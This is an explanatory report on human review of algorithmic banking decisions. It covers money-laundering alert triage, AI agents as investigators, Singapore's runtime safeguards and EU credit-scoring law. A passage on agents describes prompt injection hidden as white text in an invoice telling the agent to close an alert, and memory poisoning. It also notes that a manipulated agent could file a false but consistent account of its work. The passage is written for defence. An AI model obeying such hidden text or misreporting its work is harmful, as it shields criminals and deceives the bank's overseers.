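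*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains how human review could affect discrimination when software refers loan applications to a person because its model is uncertain. A loan officer who overrides a doubtful refusal may help an applicant from a group that was rare in the training data. But she may also refuse people whom the model would have approved, and if she does this more often to one ethnic group, her review makes discrimination worse.

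Results also vary in criminal courts, where judges use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, cites a 2019 experiment in which online workers, rather than judges, made the predictions. Those given algorithmic advice did better than those without it, but still worse than the algorithm. The review reports that real judges frequently override the algorithm, and a 2025 study found that some judges outperformed it. A bank would therefore want to know which of its reviewers improve decisions, since an average can hide a few who do among many who do not.

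### Why people miss rare cases

Reviewers can also miss rare cases even when they trust the software the right amount. A reviewer who has closed 200 harmless alerts in a row reasonably expects the next one to be harmless, and needs stronger evidence to conclude otherwise.

Suppose an analyst forms an impression of how suspicious each alert looks. On her scale, harmless alerts average 0, justified ones average 2, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. If p is the share of alerts that are justified, and a missed case is k times as costly as an unnecessary escalation, she keeps the total cost of her mistakes lowest by escalating alerts above:

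cutoff = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) / (k × p))

If half of all alerts are justified and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the cutoff is 1 and the reviewer catches 84% of the justified alerts. If only 1% are justified, the cutoff rises to 3.3 and she catches about 10%, even though her eyesight, training and effort are the same.

An analyst who treats missed cases as more serious uses a lower cutoff for escalating alerts. If she treats a missed case as 50 times as serious as an unnecessary escalation (k = 50), she catches about three-quarters of the justified alerts but also escalates 9% of the harmless ones. A manager who criticises both errors equally is in effect setting k at 1, and can expect analysts to miss most of the justified alerts.

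The analysts' expectations may also explain part of the difference between the two fraud studies. In the 2021 study, analysts approved most of the purchases even though half were fraudulent, a far higher share than they saw in their normal work. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may have lowered the analysts' performance. None of these experiments tested money-laundering analysts, who look for rarer cases and seldom learn that they missed one.

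### Acting on a doubt

A reviewer who notices a problem may still let the decision stand. Before the trade-credit experiment, many lenders had information about their customers that the model lacked, but their employers restricted how far they could depart from its recommendation. The slider let lenders change the credit limit printed in the official credit report, so they could use their judgement and still have the document they needed for approval. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from making disagreement easier rather than from new knowledge.

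In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question an AI system's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. It is one of the few recent experiments with working loan officers. Another, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, is planned to include 200 to 300 loan officers, processors and underwriters.

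The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest why reviewers may need encouragement. The 13 professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and complained that they rarely found out whether a decision had been right. Without that feedback, reviewers cannot learn which of their doubts to act on.

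Any change in behaviour may also fade. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits, according to research from 2018 cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A bank that trains reviewers to question a model should therefore measure the effect again after several months.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

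Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human review can do harm even when everyone obeys them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals for two disputed risk tools. He concluded that most research at the time showed people could not reliably do what the policies required.

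He argues that the policies make matters worse because they make a faulty system look safe. An agency can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend, because a person signs each decision. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the software vendor can blame that person. In a bank, that person might be a loan officer who has two minutes for each refusal and no way to correct the model.

Green wants algorithms to be supervised. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

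Human review can serve purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with preventing bias. A borrower who is refused a loan may value talking to someone who can explain the decision and answer for it, even if the outcome stays the same. This is a good reason for a bank to offer such conversations, but it doesn't show that the person reviewing the decision will notice a faulty score.

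The experiments by Costello and colleagues and by Lu provide better evidence for human review, since they show that people sometimes improve automated lending decisions. These findings are still compatible with Green's proposal, because he asks institutions to show that their own form of review works, and a result from one lender cannot show that review works at another.

The record of large banks raises a harder problem for Green, because institutional oversight also depends on people noticing what is wrong and acting on it. U.S. Bank and Bank of America both had test results showing that they were missing suspicious activity, yet each kept its limit on investigations for years. Green's proposal has the advantage of requiring approval from outside the institution, but supervisors would have to examine the evidence in private, because publishing a bank's money-laundering thresholds would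 help criminals avoid them.

### What an override rate cannot show

Banks often measure human review by the override rate, the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change. A low rate may mean that the model is accurate, or that nobody is checking it. The following invented figures are for 10,000 decisions:

| | Accurate model, attentive reviewers | Weak model, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
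| Errors by the model | 50 | 1,000 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 40 (80%) | 40 (4%) |
| Correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 20 | 970 |

A high rejection rate is just as ambiguous. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected advice very often, and most of them lost money by doing so.

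Counting how many overrides turned out to be right is a better measure, but in lending the bank sees the results of only one kind of override. If a loan officer approves an applicant the model rejected, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. If the officer rejects an applicant the model approved, there is no loan, so the bank can't learn whether the applicant would have repaid. A bank could fill this gap by making the loan anyway in a small random share of these cases, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

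A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If the rate falls from 5% to 0.5% in the month after managers introduce a productivity target, improvements in the model probably don't explain the whole drop.

### Seeded test alerts

Seeded alerts, which are planted test cases with known answers, measure detection directly. Suppose a bank plants 20 alerts that deserve investigation, and reviewers escalate 12. Estimated detection is 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could be much higher or lower. For small samples, the Wilson formula gives a more reliable 95% interval than the usual margin of error:

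interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 12 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 39% to 78%. If they caught all 20, the lower end would be only about 84%. With 120 of 200, the interval narrows to 53–67%.

The estimate also suggests how many real cases reviewers miss. If they escalate 54 justified alerts a day and detect 60% of them, there are about 90 in total, so they miss about 36. At the ends of the interval, they could be missing as few as 15 or as many as 84. This assumes that the planted alerts are as hard to recognise as real ones.

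To make planted alerts realistic, the bank can take old cases that led to a suspicious activity report, change the names, dates and amounts, and ask experienced investigators to confirm that the altered cases still deserve escalation. It should include difficult cases, because a test with only obvious ones would overstate the team's ability. It should also plant harmless alerts, since otherwise a reviewer who escalates everything would get a perfect score. Somebody outside the team must keep a list of the planted alerts and remove them before the bank reports an invented customer to the authorities.

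Testing analysts with planted alerts would take a modest amount of staff time. If each of the hypothetical bank's 480 analysts received one planted alert a month and spent 20 minutes on it, the tests would take 160 hours a month in total. Each month's results would measure the whole team's detection rate to within about four percentage points. But each analyst would see only 12 planted alerts a year, too few to judge an individual fairly.

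Small samples also make it hard to tell whether training has worked. An improvement from 12 out of 20 to 16 could easily be luck. The bank would need about 80 planted alerts before the training and 80 after it to have an 80% chance of confirming a real rise from 60% to 80%.

Seeded alerts test only for crimes that someone at the bank has thought of. A team could catch every planted case of structuring and still overlook a new kind of trade fraud.

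### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another analyst examines the same case without seeing the risk score or the first analyst's decision. If she knew that a colleague had closed the alert, she might look for reasons to agree.

Suppose two analysts review every alert, and each catches 60% of justified alerts and wrongly escalates 5% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent and either can escalate, together they catch 84% of justified alerts but wrongly escalate nearly 10% of harmless ones. If the bank acts only when both agree, they catch 36% of justified alerts. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because they had the same training and lack the same information, so the second review will make less difference than in this example.

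Two blind reviews also let a bank estimate how many justified alerts both analysts missed. Suppose one analyst finds 60 in a sample and the other finds 50, with 30 in common. The second analyst found half of the first one's cases, which suggests that she finds about half of all cases. The sample would then contain about 100 justified alerts. Together the analysts found 80, so they missed about 20. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of case, the number missed is higher.

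The closest evidence on the drawbacks of hiding the score comes from studies of fraud analysts. In the 2022 study, analysts who worked without a score took 54% longer than those who saw it, escalated more purchases to senior staff, and caught no more fraud. In the 2021 study, analysts without a score were slower but more accurate. Hiding the score makes a review more independent but does not reliably make it better.

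A bank would also need someone to settle disagreements between analysts. Jesus and colleagues found that analysts who saw only the transaction data agreed with each other on about 77% of purchases, though the comparison covered only a few dozen.

Reviewing every alert at the hypothetical bank a second time would take at least 480 more analysts. Reviewing a random 5% again would take 24, or about 37 if hiding the score slowed the reviewers as much as it slowed the fraud analysts. The bank could concentrate these reviews on decisions that nobody else will check, such as closed alerts and refused loans.

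A cheaper option is to have one analyst record a provisional decision before the software reveals the score. The bank can then see how often the score changes her decision and, where it later learns the outcome, whether the change was an improvement. But she may rush the provisional decision if she knows the score is coming.

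## Language models and AI agents as alert investigators

A risk score gives an analyst one number to accept or question, while an AI agent can collect the records, search the news, weigh the evidence and recommend closing the alert or opening a case. This could save most of the 20 minutes that an alert like the bakery's takes. But the analyst then has to check an investigation she did not carry out, and she may not notice if the agent never fetched an important record.

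### One alert, step by step

An agent works in rounds. *AMLBench* (2026), a test of agents that trace funds on blockchains (shared ledgers of cryptocurrency payments), describes each round with a formula:

a_t = π(g, D, H_{t−1})

The language model receives guidance on how to trace funds, descriptions of the available tools and the history of the case so far. It outputs either a request to use one or more tools or a final answer. Software runs the requested tools and adds the results to the history, and the next round begins. The investigation ends when the model outputs an answer in the required form and no more tool requests.

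Such an answer can still rest on an incomplete investigation, because the model determines when to stop and each request depends on what the earlier ones returned. If an agent searches only the past week of the bakery's transactions, it will not find the two similar transfers from the previous month, so it will have less reason to look into the company that sent the money.

| Step | What the agent does with the bakery's alert | What a person can check |
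|---|---|---|
| Collect records | Fetches transactions, the customer's profile and earlier alerts | Which searches the agent ran, for which dates, and which ones failed |
| Search for adverse news | Looks for reports of crime involving the bakery, its owner or the sending company | The articles themselves, and whether they concern the same people |
| Weigh the evidence | Compares an innocent explanation, such as an oven purchase, with a suspicious one | Each statement against the record it cites |
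| Recommend | Proposes closing the alert or opening a case | Whether the recommendation matches a judgement she made before seeing it |
| Draft the narrative | Describes the suspicion, if the case leads to a SAR | Names, dates and amounts against the bank's records |
| Close or file | Closes the alert, if the bank allows this; the BSA officer decides on a SAR | The whole file beforehand, or only a sample of automatic closures afterwards |

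In the first three steps, the analyst can check the evidence itself if her screen links each statement to the original record. Suppose the agent writes that an invoice for an oven explains the payment. She can open the invoice in half a minute and see that it is two years old. If the screen shows only the summary, she can tell only that an oven is a plausible purchase for a bakery.

Simple software can do part of the first check more reliably than a human reviewer can. The bank knows in advance which records every investigation needs, so a fixed rule can stop the AI agent from finishing until the file contains them all.

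### What banks have put into use

The Singapore bank DBS uses AI models and agents in legal and compliance work, including drafting suspicious transaction reports, the local equivalent of SARs, according to *新加坡金融管理局 (金管局) 携手金融业者为人工智能代理制定安全保障措施* (2026), a Chinese-language article in The Business Times. Another DBS system sorts corporate clients into money-laundering risk categories. In May 2026, the bank was still testing its agents for complex workflows. DBS puts the value of its AI projects in the previous year at S$1 billion, but that figure covers the whole bank and doesn't measure the accuracy of the draft reports.

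The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* reports that OCBC and UOB are also redesigning customer checks and compliance work around agents. It is unclear from this how much of the work agents already do. JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run for hours. But its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, said that longer-running agents were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

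The Asian Banker also describes a production system at a large, unnamed international bank, which the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, used as a case study. The bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes new detection rules but does not investigate alerts, and the fraud analytics team reviews every rule before it goes live. The agent has helped to write or update 75% of the bank's rules on card fraud. Fraud losses fell by more than a fifth between the first half of the 2025 financial year and the same months of 2026, and the case study attributes part of the fall to the system. Other things may have changed between those periods, so the agent's share of the improvement is uncertain.

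Saptarshi Ganguly says in McKinsey's *Banking and AI* that most banks are running many pilots but have scaled very few. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 29% of financial firms were piloting agents and 23% had gone further, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

### What researchers have tested

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a test of an agent that searches the web for news linking a person to crime. The agent retrieves and processes documents, then calculates a score called the Adverse Media Index. The usual keyword search produces many false positives or needs extensive manual review. The researchers ran the agent with several language models on politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions), people on regulators'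 watchlists, sanctioned people and "clean" names from academic sources. They report that it could distinguish high-risk from low-risk people.

A bank's own customers would be a harder test. Web pages about sanctioned people often mention the sanctions, so an agent may find the answer stated there, whereas a bank often needs to tell an innocent customer from a criminal with the same name. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the people tested have genuine adverse news. For example, an agent might flag 95% of people who have such news and 5% of those who do not. In that case, 95% of its flags would be correct if half the people tested had adverse news, but fewer than 9% would be correct if only one customer in 200 did.

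*AMLBench* uses real incidents and compares language models fairly by giving them all the same guidance, tools and workflow. But a blockchain shows each transfer from one address to the next, while a bank sees little beyond the payments that pass through its own accounts. An agent that traces stolen cryptocurrency well could therefore still fail to understand the activity of a bank customer such as a bakery.

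*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that works directly on alerts. It gathers guidance on types of crime, the customer's details, the reasons for the alert and a map of related transactions. The language model must cite evidence and list what supports its view separately from what contradicts it or is missing. The system then makes small changes to the facts and checks that the recommendation and the reasons change accordingly. For example, suppose an agent recommended a case on the bakery because the $48,000 left its account within a day. If the facts are changed so that the money stayed in the account, the agent should no longer give that reason. If it still does, the stated reason probably did not produce the recommendation.

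This method tests consistency, so it can miss errors that a model makes consistently. For example, a language model that always classified florists as low-risk would give coherent reasons for closing alerts on their accounts.

*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) concerns the last stage, drafting the suspicious activity report. Specialised agents plan the work, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and check compliance. The developers claim that the system writes reports significantly faster and more accurately than traditional methods. Drafting begins after someone has decided that a case deserves a report, so even if they are right, good drafts would not show that an agent can be trusted to close cases.

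A bank that wants an agent to recommend closures should therefore test it on the bank's own alerts and compare its performance with that of the bank's analysts. Experienced investigators should decide the correct answers without seeing the agent's files. Overall accuracy would again be a useless measure, so the bank should count wrong closures, unnecessary cases, invented facts and omitted facts separately. Under the formula used in below-threshold testing, the agent would have to recommend escalation on all of 299 justified alerts before the bank could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such alerts.

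### Errors that a reviewer may not see

Language models sometimes invent facts, such as a payment that never took place. Even a low error rate adds up over a long narrative. If narratives contain 30 factual statements each, and every statement independently has a 99.5% chance of being right, about one narrative in seven will contain at least one mistake.

An analyst can catch an invented payment by looking for it in the account records. Omissions are harder to find because nothing in the text points to them. A narrative about the bakery could describe the latest transfer accurately, with a correct citation for every sentence, but leave out the two earlier transfers that made it suspicious. The bank can look for such omissions by having analysts investigate a random sample of alerts from scratch and compare their files with the agent's.

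A well-written narrative may also discourage checking. In the experiments with fraud analysts, the explanations, which were only lists of features, made people more confident without improving their decisions. A fluent page of reasoning might have a stronger effect, although the experiments did not test one. By contrast, an analyst's hurried notes tend to show where she was unsure. A screen can partly offset the narrative's effect by showing contradicting and missing evidence first and the recommendation last.

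Criminals can hide instructions in the material an agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. The sender of the bakery's $48,000 could add a line of white text to an invoice, stating that the bank has already verified the customer and that the alert should be closed. A person reading the invoice would not see the line, but the agent might follow it. Instructions could also be hidden in payment references and company websites. The Asian Banker describes a related attack, memory poisoning, in which false material enters the information an agent stores and influences its later work. One fake website could then affect many customers' alerts.

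Telling an agent to ignore commands hidden in documents is not certain to work, so the bank should also limit what the agent can do. If the agent can read records but cannot close alerts, a hidden command can only cause it to give bad advice. The bank can plant documents with hidden commands among its test alerts to see how often the agent's advice changes.

Some developers use a second language model to check the first. *Co-Investigator AI* includes a validation agent of this kind, and some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 40 files out of 1,000, and a checking model catches 90% of mistakes. If the two models fail independently, four faulty files remain. If 20 of the mistakes come from a weakness that both models share, the checker misses those 20 and catches 18 of the rest, leaving 22 faulty files. Using a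 checker from another developer may help, but it could have learned from much of the same text. A checker also cannot notice that a record is missing if it sees only the agent's file. A model or person able to search the original records has a better chance of noticing.

### What the checking costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. Computing, which providers charge for by the token (a fragment of text), makes up 20–25%. These figures do not cover alert review or fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey drew them from its experience with clients, and it has an interest in selling advice on the subject.

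Opening an account for a new customer is closer to compliance work. McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10–20% of an agent's runs in this process. In its illustrative example, five to seven agents and two to four teams of people reduce the cost per customer from $50–150 to $10–30.

A hypothetical calculation suggests that staff time would also account for most of the cost of alert review. If an agent reads 200,000 tokens in total and writes 5,000, it costs $1.15 at the prices McKinsey gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in July 2026. An analyst who costs $100,000 a year and works 1,540 productive hours costs about $1.08 a minute, so a 20-minute investigation costs about $22. If she instead spends five minutes checking the agent's file, the review costs $6.56, and her time accounts for 82% of that.

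The bank then has a strong reason to shorten the human check. Halving the price of computing would save 58 cents per alert, while cutting the check from five minutes to two would save $3.25, or about $33,000 a day across 10,090 alerts. McKinsey advises companies to simplify reviews that need costly human intervention. In customer service, a bank that simplifies too far will learn of it from customer complaints, but it will get no complaint from a money launderer whose alert it wrongly closed.

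### Job plans at HSBC and Standard Chartered

In March 2026, HSBC was considering job cuts but had not decided on them. The changes could take three to five years, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times as *HSBC mulls over job cuts that could impact around 20,000 roles*. One unnamed source put the total at about 20,000 roles, or a tenth of the workforce. The assessment was at an early stage and included posts that the bank would not refill when staff left. HSBC declined to comment, but its chief financial officer, Pam Kaur, said publicly that AI could make know-your-customer teams and transaction monitoring more cost-efficient.

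On 19 May 2026 Standard Chartered said it would cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, as Choudhury, Wee and Wong report in *StanChart planning to lay off thousands of support staff amid AI push*. These functions, which include risk management and compliance, employed 52,271 people at the end of 2025, so a 15% cut would be about 7,800 roles. Press estimates range from the 7,000 that Tom's Hardware's *Standard Chartered plans to cut 7,000 jobs in AI push* attributes to Reuters to the 8,000 in 凤凰网's *渣打银行CEO温特斯谈AI冲击就业* (2026), a Chinese news report.

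Chief executive Bill Winters described the plan as "job role reductions in favour of the machines" (*AI replaces ‘lower-value human capital’, StanChart CEO says*, The Business Times). In November he said automation had removed about 25,000 roles over 11 years, but that the bank had created others and still employed about 100,000 people.

Both banks' totals cover many kinds of work, so they do not show how many alert reviewers either bank expects to lose. A bank that removes most of its first reviewers could eventually lack people able to check an agent's work, because new investigators get their practice on ordinary alerts. A bank could instead use agents to investigate more alerts. Bank of America expected to need 750 additional employees after it lowered its threshold, and an agent that halved the time per investigation would have made that change much cheaper.

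### Singapore's checks at runtime

A bank can also put automatic checks between an agent and the systems it acts on. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper on such checks, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). MAS explained in its announcement that agents increasingly work "at speed beyond practical human intervention" (reproduced in Caproasia, *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

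Under SAFR, an agent must submit a "governance envelope" before it acts. This is a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the system then verifies the agent's identity against a register and retrieves the relevant controls from the bank's rulebook, which can include laws, internal policies and a user's instructions. A "disposition engine" checks the proposed action against these controls and chooses one of four outcomes. The examples below are invented.

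| Outcome | Effect | Example for an alert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The action does not happen | The agent tries to file a SAR that the BSA officer has not approved |
| Escalate | A person reviews the action first | The agent proposes closing an alert on a customer with an earlier SAR |
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | The agent fetches the customer's transactions |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, and the system flags it for monitoring | The agent closes a type of alert that it has only recently begun to handle |

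*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that determine the outcome: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. A bank applying these factors to alerts should treat closing an alert as difficult to reverse, because in practice hardly anyone reopens one. If the bank treated closure as reversible because it is on paper, three of the five factors would favour letting the agent proceed, since closure also moves no money and does the customer no harm.

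The white paper also criticises how systems now escalate problems to people, often through an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record of the response. Knight Capital's staff received 97 emails of this kind before the market opened. The SAFR audit log records the agent's envelope, the instructions and rules that applied, the outcome and the reasons for it, and how long each stage took. Any change to earlier entries leaves evidence.

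These controls limit what an agent may do but are less effective at showing whether its conclusion is right. The white paper acknowledges that a manipulated agent could submit a false but consistent account of its work. Boksic recommends comparing that account with an independent record of the agent's requests to other systems. His company sells software that makes such records, but the suggestion is sound.

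Auditors may need more than a log to reconstruct an agent's action. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) calls for banks to keep everything required to do so, including the exact data the agent's tools exchanged, the model's settings and the thresholds in force. If an outside provider will not release the model or its settings, the paper recommends delegating less or running a model locally. It also recommends that banks reauthorise an agent whenever the underlying model changes. An alert agent that passed a test on 299 justified alerts in March would need a new test if the provider replaced the model in April.

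Outsiders cannot inspect the limits that a bank's runtime controls enforce on AI agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a separate document that sets out what an agent may do and how well the bank has tested those limits.

### Whether a person should approve everything

The usual argument for requiring human approval only for risky steps is cost. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests that a suspected fraud or a rejected loan may need human judgement, while an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions may not. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly calls for oversight that is "risk-tiered rather than absolute". An unusual payment would go to a person, and a severe anomaly would suspend the agent's authority. The Financial Stability Board also leans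 towards supervising agents' limits rather than approving each decision.

Universal human approval has worked in practice at one bank, where staff review every fraud rule its agent proposes. But one rule can apply to millions of payments, so each review takes very little staff time per payment. Reviewing each decision to close an alert would take far more staff time relative to its effect, because each decision affects only one customer.

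Whether universal approval is practical for alerts depends on what people must approve. If an agent takes 40 steps per alert, the invented bank would need about 400,000 approvals a day. Approving only the final recommendations, at five minutes each, would take 120 analysts, a quarter of the present team, which is expensive but possible. Managers might then cut the five minutes until analysts were approving recommendations with barely any review. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, warns that human checkpoints for agents must be adapted to automation bias.

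Selective review has a different weakness because somebody must identify the risky cases in advance. Albu, writing for The Paypers, describes an agent that handles most money-laundering cases alone and passes complex or ambiguous ones to an analyst. If the agent decides which cases are ambiguous, an instruction hidden in an invoice can produce the wrong recommendation and keep the case from the analyst. Assembling documents is also riskier here than in Pan's example, because a missing record can make a suspicious case look simple.

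For money-laundering alerts, having a person approve every closure is the safer starting point, and a bank could relax this for one type of alert at a time as test results accumulate. Once it does, the conditions for sending a case to a person should use facts that the agent cannot change, such as the amount, the country and any earlier SARs. Investigators should also review a random sample of the remaining closures. Pan proposes measuring where human checks catch serious problems and where they only add delay. These crimes are so rare that a reviewer may correctly approve every closure for weeks, so the bank would need planted alerts to distinguish a useless check from one that has had nothing to catch.

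## When the law requires a human decision about a customer

A bank can largely choose whether an analyst must approve every alert closure that an AI agent proposes. It has less freedom when software refuses a loan or closes an account, because several laws then require human involvement, an explanation, or both.

These laws contain three duties that are easy to confuse. The first is to have a person decide or reconsider an individual customer's case. The second is to supervise the system, which a bank can do without anyone reading a particular customer's file. The third is to give the customer an explanation, which software can write.

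Suppose a team watches a credit model all day and can switch it off, while the model refuses 500 applicants. The team is supervising the model, but no person has decided any of the 500 cases, and the applicants may not know why the bank refused them.

| Law | Let a person decide | Supervise the system | Explain the outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes, for significant decisions made solely by software, with exceptions | No separate duty | Yes, for the same decisions | Applies since May 2018 |
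| EU AI Act | No | Yes, for credit scoring of individuals | Yes | High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation | Yes, for listed decisions | Only for AI output that banks share with each other | Yes, except about reports to the authorities | Applies from 10 July 2027 |
| UK data protection law, as reformed in 2025 | Mostly on request | No separate duty | Information about the decision | New rules apply since 5 February 2026 |
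| US credit laws | No | No | Yes, with specific reasons | In force |

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right applies whether the decision comes from a points-based scorecard or a machine-learning model. It belongs only to individuals, so a bakery owner has it when she borrows in her own name, but a bakery that is a limited company does not.

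Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a prohibition. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a company can break the rule even if the customer never objects. The prohibition has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the customer has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

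A bank cannot make a prohibited automated decision lawful by offering a human review later, because that review is a safeguard for decisions that an exception already permits. It is also not obvious when automation is "necessary" for a contract, though a bank that receives 10,000 loan applications a day through its app has a better argument than one that receives 50.

### How a credit score became a decision

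*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

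If that were right, Article 22 would apply only to the lender. The CJEU disagreed, in four steps:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that the term may include a "measure" that significantly affects someone. The term is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
2. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically by evaluating personal data, which is profiling. This met the condition that the decision rest solely on automated processing.
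3. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score itself therefore affected the applicant significantly.
4. Since the score met all the conditions, producing it was an automated decision, at least where the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court supported this reading by considering what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation, because it would not have made a decision. The lender would owe her one but could not give it, because it does not know how the agency calculated the score. She would therefore lose protection that she would have had if one company had both calculated the score and decided on the loan.

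This argument is persuasive for scores a bank buys but weaker for scores it calculates itself, because the bank then has all the information and cannot blame another company. It is unsettled whether an internal score already counts as a decision if a loan officer at the same bank then relies heavily on it.

It can also be hard to tell whether a lender draws strongly on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks do, so its conclusion that the score was a decision rested on a factual finding. Refusal rates alone can mislead. Suppose a lender refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but 90 of the 97 also earn too little to qualify. The 97% refusal rate would look decisive in court, but the score alone accounts for at most seven of the refusals.

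The CJEU also did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. It left the referring court to decide whether Germany's provision on credit scores could authorise the scoring. That court had seriously doubted whether the provision was compatible with EU law, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation.

### What a customer can ask to know

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the explanation that a customer can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too poor. The agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and said only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

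The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither an algorithm's formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because few customers could use either to challenge the result. A company cannot avoid the duty by pointing out that its model is complex.

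The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. This would have helped the nurse whose bank recorded her fortnightly pay as her monthly pay. If the bank had told her which income it used, and that twice the amount would have raised her score from 560 to about 680, she would have seen the mistake at once. A list of the scorecard's 30 weights probably would not have revealed it. But the bank chooses which changes to mention, and if it had told her only that a smaller loan would have passed, that could have been true and still hidden the error.

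If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the customer may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### Credit scoring and fraud detection under the AI Act

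The EU AI Act classes AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk, but excepts AI used to detect financial fraud. Because the exception depends on purpose, a bank that used its fraud model's output to set the interest rate on a loan would have difficulty arguing that the model only detected fraud. The Act does not list banks' money-laundering monitoring as a high-risk use, so the duties for high-risk systems will generally not apply to it either.

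Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system's developer to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties.

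None of this requires a person to approve each loan. The team watching the model that refused 500 applicants might comply fully with Article 14, but each refusal would still need an exception under the GDPR. The AI Act does add a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a person made the final decision with the system's help.

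The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Some other parts of the Act already apply. According to banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking*, the German financial supervisor BaFin now checks whether firms use prohibited AI practices and whether they tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

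It is not always clear which credit systems count as AI. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a scorecard whose points were set by staff judgement should fall outside the Act. Scorecards with statistically estimated points are harder to classify. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* warns that statistical methods may raise questions of scope when firms combine them with automated inference, adaptive elements or decision-making functions. Banks may therefore have to assume that the Act applies to these scorecards.

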